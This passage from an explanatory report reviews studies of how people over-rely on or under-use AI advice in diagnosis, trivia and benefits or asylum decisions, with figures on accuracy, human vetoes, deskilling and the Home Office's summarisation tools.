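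In the same results, people with access to the chatbot got about 51 per cent of the questions right overall, against 46 per cent for people without it. The chatbot helped slightly even though it was wrong half the time, because right advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14. This is partly due to the choice of test. People get most of these questions wrong on their own, so right advice has more room to raise their scores than wrong advice has to lower them.

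Access to the chatbot also raised self-rated confidence, which averaged 77.0 per cent among people who had it and 65.3 per cent among those who did not. Participants who happened to receive more wrong advice were not significantly less confident than the rest.

The second experiment limited about half of its 485 participants to 30 seconds per question. They followed wrong advice 72.3 per cent of the time, against 74.6 per cent for people without a limit. The limit had a larger effect when people answered without the chatbot, lowering their accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. In the pooled data, people under time pressure who saw a wrong answer rejected it and found the right one 6 per cent of the time, and rejected it but still got the question wrong 14 per cent of the time.

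The third experiment tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Shaw and Nave gave some of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was correct. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had not simply become more suspicious of the chatbot.

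Shaw and Nave tested the money and the feedback only together, so it is not clear which made the difference. This matters for a benefits office, which can reward accuracy but can rarely give officials immediate feedback. An official may not learn of a wrong refusal until months later, if the claimant appeals, and may never learn of it otherwise.

Wrong advice still made participants less accurate when they received both money and feedback. They were right 64.2 per cent of the time without the chatbot but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong, a drop of about 19 percentage points. In the control group, accuracy fell by about 12 points, from 42.4 to 30.7 per cent. The incentives raised accuracy in every condition, including the one without the chatbot, so it had further to fall when the advice was wrong.

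Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as with a calculator. By their count, people surrendered 73 per cent of the time when they opened the chat and the AI's answer was wrong. That count includes everyone who adopted a wrong answer, even a participant who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, so it doesn't show how often people accepted answers with little scrutiny. Shaw and Nave also say that surrender is not always irrational, since relying on a better system can be sensible.

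People who reported more trust in AI accepted more wrong answers, and those who did better on a two-minute test of general reasoning accepted fewer.

### The disappearance of "I don't know"

A person who is unsure does not always have to give an answer. The benefits official can write to the hospital again before deciding, which delays the claim but avoids a guess. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether access to a model makes people less willing to withhold an answer.

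In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they did not know. Some could also get an answer from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that nearly always got these questions wrong. After the first experiment, the researchers replaced the live model with recordings of its wrong answers.

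In some conditions of the last three experiments, participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The table shows the percentage of questions that participants declined to answer.

| Experiment | Participants | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, live model | 314 | 36 | 6 |
| Second, recorded answers | 310 | 44 | 3 |
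| Third, no money at stake | 812 in both conditions | 17 | 1 |
| Third, money at stake | | 21 | 2 |
| Fourth, no money at stake | 843 in both conditions | 32 | 2 |
| Fourth, money at stake | | 41 | 8 |
| Fifth, no money at stake | 853 in both conditions | 35 | 1 |
| Fifth, money at stake | | 39 | 7 |

In the fifth experiment, the model's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as summaries often do above search results. People still almost entirely stopped saying they did not know.

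With no money at stake, people without the model got 27.5 per cent of the questions right, and people with it got 9.2 per cent. Some participants must therefore have given up right answers for wrong ones, so the model did more than encourage guesses from people who had no idea. People were also much more confident with the model. In the third experiment, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100.

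Having money at stake made people a little more careful. In the third experiment, they asked for the model's answer on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 when no money was at stake, and they got more answers right. Based on that experiment's average results, a participant with money at stake would still lose about 38 cents over the six questions with the model and about 8 cents without it.

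Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, since the tool was unreliable. But the participants did not know this. Nobody told them after each question whether the tool had been right, and a person who has used chatbots for years may reasonably expect one to give the correct colour of a uniform in a well-known film. The researchers also checked three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. With one of those models, accepting its answer instead of saying "I don't know" might have been the right choice on most questions.

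The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that people could not tell when the model was wrong than that they were careless. That distinction matters less to the person affected by the decision. If an official would have asked for another medical report but instead refuses the claim because the model gave an answer, the decision is worse, even if it seemed reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people also stop withholding judgment when the advice is usually right.

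### Do experts notice more?

Answering film trivia and trick questions is very different from making decisions in a hospital or a government office, and most participants in this research are not experts. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people, and about half of the 22 listed this as a limitation. Doctors and experienced caseworkers have more knowledge to check an answer against, and more reason to check it.

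A small randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

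Three other physicians marked the diagnoses and the reasoning without knowing which group they came from. Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent, and those who received some wrong ones scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

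These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained wrong advice. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the adjusted loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. Every doctor had access to a model, so the trial shows how much worse they did with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they would have done better with no advice. Every doctor had also been trained, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped, only that it did not make them immune to wrong advice. Researchers in Lahore later tested whether nudges would help.

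Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors learn from experience that a system is wrong. Their two experiments included 223 people who were recruited through an online platform and said they were physicians. The AI was a fictitious classification system, not a language model, and it labelled each patient as either highly sensitive or not very sensitive to a treatment.

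The disease and the treatment were fictitious too. Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time, chose whether to treat each one, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were useless for deciding whom to treat. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. A physician who treated patients with each label and kept track of the results could have discovered this.

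Most physicians did not. They treated 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56 per cent of the others. At those rates, about five fewer of the 30 patients in the second group would recover. Afterwards the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both groups. They gave it 69.5 for the first group and 51.0 for the second.

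In the second experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without the treatment, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians rated it 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the rest. The labels did not cause all of this error, because people often come to believe in a useless remedy when most patients recover anyway, with or without an AI. The 20-point difference between the two groups, which were identical apart from the labels, is better evidence of the labels' influence.

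Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have behaved sensibly. Doctors learn to work within established classifications and not to challenge them without a strong reason. These physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and had heard nothing to suggest that the system was experimental. The experiments also had no comparison group that received labels from a human colleague, so they cannot show that doctors defer more to an AI than to a specialist. They do show that physicians can make little use of evidence against a system even when they have it in front of them.

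Experience may still help when people can check the advice against something they know. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study in which experienced primary care physicians resisted wrong AI advice better than medical students did on the same diagnostic task. Xu, who explains the results in the article, suggests that experts can judge an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may take the explanation itself as evidence.

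These results are compatible. The physicians in the trial with fictitious illnesses had no relevant knowledge, while those in Pakistan were diagnosing real kinds of illness but still became less accurate. For the benefits office, the comparison with students is the most worrying because it fits Bainbridge's concern about operators who never learned to do the work by hand.

### Why people accept wrong answers

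Fluency may be one reason people accept a model's wrong answers. Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat a model's fluent, confident answers as authoritative and examine them less closely. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough to reply. Both explanations are plausible, but neither team compared fluent wrong answers with clumsily worded ones.

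In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that drew on several kinds of data, people correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent of the time with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Explanations improved appropriate reliance overall by two to four points, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. This is indirect evidence that people did not use the explanations to check the advice, since checking should have led them to override wrong advice more often.

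Fluency cannot be the whole cause, though. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw only a label, with no persuasive prose, and the label still affected whom they treated.

Another proposed cause is that accepting an answer saves effort. Checking it properly can take as long as working it out, which removes much of the reason for asking. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of thinking against the benefit of being right, and are less likely to over-rely on an AI when a mistake might mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. The experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues fit this account, since people relied less on wrong advice when they had money to gain. Most of them still accepted it, but the rewards were tiny. A doctor who fears harming a patient has a much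 stronger reason to check, but less time to do it.

Using a model may also make people overconfident. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had searched the internet overrated their own ability to explain things, apparently because they confused what they could look up with what they knew. Something similar would explain why participants were so sure of wrong answers about films they might never have seen. It would also make errors harder to correct, because an official who feels certain has little reason to review a decision. In the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, people were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice, though the answers they felt surer of were more often right.

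Following advice can also hide the evidence against it. The physicians who rarely treated patients with the second label saw few of them recover on the treatment, and the less often they treated such patients, the lower they rated its effect. The same could easily happen with benefit claims. If officials follow a model's wrong advice to refuse people whose condition comes and goes, the office will have no records of such people receiving the benefit and turning out to qualify, so its files will appear to confirm the advice.

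None of these accounts alone explains why people seem to follow AI advice so readily when they usually discount advice from others, a contrast Marcoccia and colleagues find striking. The difference may come partly from the methods. In the older research, people had already given an answer and had something to defend, whereas participants in the experiments on films and reasoning could see the model's answer before forming their own. The older studies also mostly asked for estimates, which people can adjust a little without admitting they were wrong.

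### Planted errors and ordinary errors

In all of these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a useful model would be. Shaw and Nave made it wrong about half the time. The trial in Pakistan included errors in three of the six cases, Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model almost always got wrong, and the labels that Vinas and colleagues used carried no information. Researchers do this so that they can observe enough errors without recruiting too many people. If a model were wrong once in 100 cases, an experiment with six questions per person would need thousands of participants.

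These results don't directly predict what would happen in an office or a hospital. A 14-point loss in accuracy across six cases, three of them with planted errors, does not mean that doctors who use a model lose 14 points in ordinary work. If errors were rarer, the total harm would probably be much smaller, and the benefit of correct advice would be larger.

People may accept a larger share of a model's wrong answers as those answers become rarer. After accepting 99 good recommendations, a person has little reason to examine the next one, whereas frequent mistakes might have made them suspicious. Bainbridge observed that even motivated people cannot watch for rare events for long, which suggests that a more reliable model would be harder to supervise. The experiments with frequent errors may therefore underestimate how often people would accept a wrong answer from a more reliable model.

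Ordinary errors may also be easier or harder to recognise than planted ones. The tempting answers in the reasoning test matched mistakes that people already make, so they were unusually hard to spot. A citation to a regulation on the wrong benefit would be easier to catch, while a summary that omits one hospital letter would be harder, because nothing on the page looks wrong. GPT-4o is well behind current systems, but this matters less than it might seem, because the researchers chose its errors and measured how people respond to a wrong answer, not how often a model gives one.

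Decisions can also improve even as over-reliance rises. Suppose a model is wrong on five claims in 100, and officials accept four of those five errors. A later version is wrong on only one claim in 100, but the officials have stopped checking altogether, so they accept that error. By the usual measures, over-reliance has risen, from accepting 80 per cent of wrong recommendations to accepting all of them. Yet the model's mistakes now harm one claimant in 100 instead of four.

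## Do people with a model decide better than either alone?

Letting an official overrule a model can make decisions less accurate. The official may catch some of the model's mistakes but may also reject correct recommendations, and when the model is usually right, there are more correct recommendations to reject than mistakes to catch. If the official accepts every recommendation, the decisions are only as accurate as the model.

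### The arithmetic of a veto

Let m be the model's error rate, r the share of its errors that the person corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overrules. The veto improves accuracy only if

m × r > (1 − m) × w

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong and an official corrects 20 per cent of those errors, or 20 claims. If the official also wrongly overrules 20 of the model's 900 right recommendations, about 2.2 per cent, there is no net gain. If the model gets only ten claims wrong, the same official corrects two, and wrongly overruling just two of the 990 right recommendations, about 0.2 per cent, cancels the benefit.

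The table gives the break-even value of w, above which the veto does more harm than good.

| Model's error rate | Person corrects 20% of errors | Person corrects 50% | Person corrects 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

A correction rate of 20 per cent isn't especially pessimistic, since the control group in Shaw and Nave's third experiment rejected only a fifth of the wrong advice it saw.

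The condition treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Stopping a disabled person's only income is worse than paying someone for a month too long. If each error officials correct does ten times as much harm as each error they introduce, the break-even value of w rises tenfold, from 0.2 to 2 per cent for the model that is wrong once in 100 claims. Letting officials overrule only refusals might therefore reduce harm even if letting them overrule every kind of decision would increase it.

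In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatologists 16 questions each. The dermatologists first answered alone. They could then revise each answer after seeing one from CORA, a system that used the language model Llama-4 Scout and cited medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

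By that comparison CORA was a clear success. But the counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. Of the 92 decisions on which it was wrong, the physicians finished with the right answer on 31, so r was about 34 per cent. Of the 644 on which it was right, they finished with a wrong answer on 67, so w was about 10 per cent, above the break-even value of 4.8 per cent. Leaving the final answer to the physicians lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

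In most of those 67 decisions, the physicians kept their own wrong answer after seeing the right one. They were also poor at spotting the more plausible errors. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the cited sources seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where one did.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for accuracy with advice that helps to explain where r and w come from. In the terms used here, it implies

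r = h × s

w = (1 − h) × (1 − t)

where h is how often the person is right alone, s is their relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice) and t is their relative AI reliance (adopting right advice). The formula assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the model's, and that nobody abandons an answer the model agrees with. A person who is better at the task alone corrects more errors and introduces fewer, even if they are no better at judging advice.

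Berger and colleagues applied this approach to ten datasets from earlier experiments, with more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and rearrests. The AI, usually a specialised classifier, was right 77 per cent of the time. People switched to its answer in only 34 per cent of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own answer in 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong and they had been right. For every 100 decisions, people kept about ten right answers by rejecting wrong advice but missed about 14 by rejecting correct advice.

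Here people trusted the advice too little, perhaps because they had usually answered before seeing it. Berger and colleagues suggest using such independent answers by having a person and an AI judge each case separately. If the two disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. Applied to the same data, this procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points on average. It needs the second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases, which an office with a backlog may not have the staff for.

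### The evidence up to 2024

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 50 American doctors, run in late 2023. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also consult GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Graders scored the responses without knowing who had written them, giving points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

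The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

Goh and colleagues think the wording of requests may explain this. They had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 and gave it each case in full, while the doctors could ask it whatever they liked. Five of the 25 doctors using GPT-4 had never used a language model before. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, since a model can fill in every box of a form without tiring. On either explanation, a hospital cannot predict how well its doctors will do with the model from how well the model scores by itself.

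*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which allows comparison between experiments with different scales. A value of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

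Results differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. In decisions, where people chose among fixed options, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.27). It did better in creating content, such as text or images (g = 0.19), although with only 34 results this gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI the routine detail, while in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers.

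The result also depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Combinations beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46) but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People who know birds can probably tell when the AI has misidentified one, while people who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for correcting the AI.

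Another experiment on lie detection found a larger loss of accuracy. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw predictions from a model that was 90 per cent accurate were right only 76 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had told them about the model's accuracy and confidence.

### Does the pattern hold with newer models?

Unlike the trial by Goh and colleagues, most trials since 2024 have found that language models help doctors. But doctors using a model still tend to score below the model alone.

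*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 doctors with a customised version of GPT-4, using the cases and scoring from that earlier trial. The doctors pasted the whole case into the system, so the model no longer depended on their choice of questions. One group could use the model's analysis from the start, while the other first answered using conventional resources and then received a summary of where the model agreed and disagreed with them. Both groups scored higher than those first answers, which served as the baseline in place of a separate control group.

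*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a French-led randomised trial in which 97 doctors diagnosed difficult kidney cases. One group worked alone. The other answered first, then saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's first three.

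| Study | Doctors without a model | Doctors with a model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% (model first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues, Llama-4 Scout with sources | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The studies measured different things, so only the figures within a row are comparable. Of the four, the trial by Everett and colleagues is the one in which people using the model came closest to matching the model alone. Its lead over the doctors who used it was small enough to be chance. The trial's abstract gives the model's score as 90 per cent rather than 87.

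In the kidney trial, the doctors' problem was almost entirely under-reliance on GPT-5. They corrected only 85 of the 178 answers on which they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one was changed to a wrong answer after a wrong suggestion. The doctors' caution did far more harm than good with GPT-5, though doctors who resist bad advice this well would be valuable overseers of a weak model.

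Before they saw any suggestion, doctors in that trial's GPT-5 group were right 25.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.2 per cent for the group that worked alone. They may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, or the groups may have differed by chance. This gap is a reason to judge the model's benefit by the difference of about 20 points between the two groups rather than by the larger gain within the GPT-5 group.

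Less experienced people can gain even more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, participants got 77.5 per cent of leading diagnoses right with a language model and 32.4 per cent without. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, senior physicians improved from 59 to 83 per cent after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and less senior ones from 42 to 69 per cent. The second study had no control group, and the physicians reviewed the same 40 cases both times, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the cases again.

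The broadest recent evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review of generative AI that AI agents carry out and update as new studies appear. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the 2024 review. As in 2024, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure was −0.23 in 2024, and because the margins of error overlap, the change is only weak evidence of a decline. The newer figure also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself.

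In the new review, people and AI did better together when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the studies in which they did so may also differ from the rest in other ways, and they checked only small samples of the data their agents extracted. Still, the finding makes sense, because if a model checks dates and payment records while an official judges the medical letters, neither has to overrule the other on work the other does better.

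This does not mean that models outperform doctors in ordinary practice. In a written case, someone has already selected the relevant facts, and there is usually a single answer. Bentegeac and colleagues say that such cases cannot justify replacing clinicians. They cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies in which language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Where the person is better than the model, the break-even condition is much easier to meet.

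### What gets lost in conversation

Members of the public usually have no case file to paste in, so they have to decide what to mention. Bean and colleagues (2025), an Oxford-led team, studied this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever sources they liked.

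Models given the full scenarios named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

In about half of a small sample of conversations, the person's first message left out details the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two out of three conversations, often alongside wrong ones, but many people then left it out of their answer. About as much information was lost between the full scenario and the conversation as between the conversation and the final answer. The models were also inconsistent. Two people who described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words received opposite advice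 about whether to seek emergency care.

These models are now old, and a current one may respond to an incomplete description with better questions. But more medical knowledge would not have helped much here, since the models already contained enough to produce the right answers. A claimant who asks a chatbot whether to appeal could likewise easily leave out the one fact the appeal depends on.

Conversation with a model can produce gains that one-way advice usually does not. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. Alone, people got 55.5 per cent right. Working with GPT-4o raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, to above the model's own score of 71 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that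 scored 39 per cent alone, raised people's accuracy by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the model could not answer by itself, so they were not merely copying its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with explanations and could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. The contrast suggests that being able to question the model matters, although the two datasets came from different tasks and different people.

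Their finding is hard to reconcile with those of Goh and Bean, whose participants could also hold a conversation. The type of question may explain part of the difference. A multiple-choice question contains everything needed to answer it and lists the possible answers, so a person has little to leave out when asking the model and can check each option. Skill may also explain part of the difference. Riedl and Weidmann found that the people who did best alone were not always those who did best with a model, and that people who were better at working out what the model knew gained more from it. An agency that picks reviewers by how well they assess claims unaided may not get the people who work best with a model.

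### Practice, feedback and deskilling

Most experiments last an hour or less, which leaves people little time to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only ten told any participants whether their answers were right. When people received both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.3, though the range of plausible values included zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse (g = −0.31). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them may explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, the average results understate what trained people could do in a job where they soon find out whether they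 were right, which is seldom the case in benefits decisions.

Long use of a model could also make people worse at working without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for finding polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The tool analyses images during the examination and is not a language model. The researchers compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, the type of polyp that matters most for cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 examinations.

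This was an observational study, and the patients before and after were not the same. For example, the earlier group included more women, who are less likely to have adenomas. The researchers adjusted for this and other differences, but Zhou thinks some bias probably remains. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The drop may be due to doctors losing skill, doctors paying less attention because they had come to expect a prompt, or partly a change in the patients.

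A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such drop. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of a similar tool. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the tool and 27.2 per cent after losing it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors found more while they had the tool, but after adjustment for the patients they saw, they did no better or worse after losing it than before they had it.

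The two results are partly compatible. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure were 0.69 times what they had been before, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.89. For experienced doctors in Norway, the range was 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes the Polish estimate but allows for a smaller loss. Both studies covered a period of months and concerned a visual skill, so they are only a loose guide to whether officials who read model-written summaries for five years can still assess a 140-page file.

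Deskilling need not harm patients while the tool works. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without, a larger gain than the loss in Poland. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a similar benefit from a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, where AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. The harm from lost skill appears when the tool is unavailable or wrong. A person whose own judgement becomes less accurate corrects fewer of the model's errors and overrules more of its right answers, so a human veto that once improved decisions overall may stop improving them.

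### Decisions that accuracy cannot settle

An agency can test officials, the model and the two together on its own files to see which is most accurate. Accuracy may not settle the choice, though, because a person may be there to answer for errors as well as to prevent them. In the study of skin doctors, leaving the final answer to the physicians led to about five more wrong answers in every 100 than accepting CORA's. Some patients might accept those extra errors to have a doctor who is responsible for the diagnosis, and others would rather have the right diagnosis. A trial can measure the extra errors, but it cannot show whether people should accept them, or whether a hospital could make someone responsible in a way that adds fewer.

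An overall score also doesn't show who the errors harm. Two arrangements may each get 50 claims in 1,000 wrong, one by refusing 50 people who qualify and the other by paying 50 who do not. Every experiment described here also needed agreed right answers to score decisions against, and these may not exist for claims that depend on what Moor called fuzzy standards.

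## Does a model that only retrieves and summarises leave the decision with the person?

In most of the experiments described so far, a model gave an answer and a person accepted or rejected it. An agency can instead use the model only to find and summarise documents, and have an official read the results and decide. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses language models this way when it decides who gets asylum.

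### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

Someone who claims asylum in Britain has a long interview about what happened to them and what they fear. A caseworker, who may not have conducted the interview, then decides whether the claimant genuinely fears persecution for a reason such as religion or political opinion, and whether they would be reasonably likely to face it if they returned. The caseworker relies mainly on the interview to judge the fear and on reports about the country to judge the danger.

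The Home Office has a tool for each kind of evidence. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises the interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search is a chatbot that finds and summarises the ministry's notes on conditions in the claimant's country. Neither tool recommends an outcome. The caseworker still has to judge whether the claimant's account is credible, apply the law and write the decision.

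*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that all caseworkers got the search tool in July 2025 and the summaries in April 2026. Alsherif works for Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against the tools. The briefing identifies the model behind both tools as GPT-4o, which is now old, but the government has not named the model in any published document.

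The minister, Alex Norris, said in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament on 28 April 2026, that caseworkers cannot "use the tool to decide an asylum claim" and must read all the evidence before deciding one. The tool does not recommend a decision, but a caseworker short of time could still read the summary, skim the transcript and refuse the claim. The Home Office has not published any technical measure that would prevent this.

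### What the pilots measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small pilots of both tools between May and December 2024. Some caseworkers used a tool while others in the same units worked without it, and all logged their own cases.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
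| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |

The savings are worth having. At the end of September 2025, 62,171 asylum cases were waiting for a first decision. If both savings held in every case and could be added together, clearing that backlog would take about 62,000 fewer hours, or roughly a year's work for 39 people. Claimants would also spend less time waiting to learn whether they can stay.

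Of the users surveyed, 77 per cent thought that a summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it gave the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries. For policy search, 79 per cent were confident that its answers reflected the country notes accurately and 5 per cent (two of the 39 people surveyed) were not. Users' confidence is a poor substitute for a count of errors, which the Home Office did not publish for policy search.

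It did publish one for the summaries. Specialists checked each summary before any caseworker saw it, and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or missing information. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the pilot could not show what happens when a flawed summary reaches a caseworker.

Reviewers checked the quality of a sample of decisions from each group. They upheld a similar proportion in both, and none of the faults they recorded related to the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected quality. But it did not publish the sample size, and even all the logged cases would have been too few to rule out a substantial effect. If caseworkers normally grant about half of claims, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 11 percentage points between groups of 334 and 95, so a summary that turned one grant in 20 into a refusal would probably have gone unnoticed.

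The Home Office checked for over-reliance by interviewing caseworkers, and none of the 11 asked about the summaries felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. The pilot did not give the same file to caseworkers with and without a summary, which would have shown whether the summary changed the result. It also did not measure how often caseworkers working from the transcript alone missed something important, so nobody can tell whether a 9 per cent failure rate is worse than that of a tired person reading 50 pages.

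### The objection to new text

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned and published in March 2026, makes the fullest case against the tools. The lawyers mainly argue that both tools write new text, whereas an index would only organise existing text. The law requires a caseworker to consider every material fact, but a summary may leave one out, and a caseworker who relies on the summary will decide without it. The lawyers see a significant risk that such a decision would be unlawful, and the claimant could be sent back to a country where they face torture.

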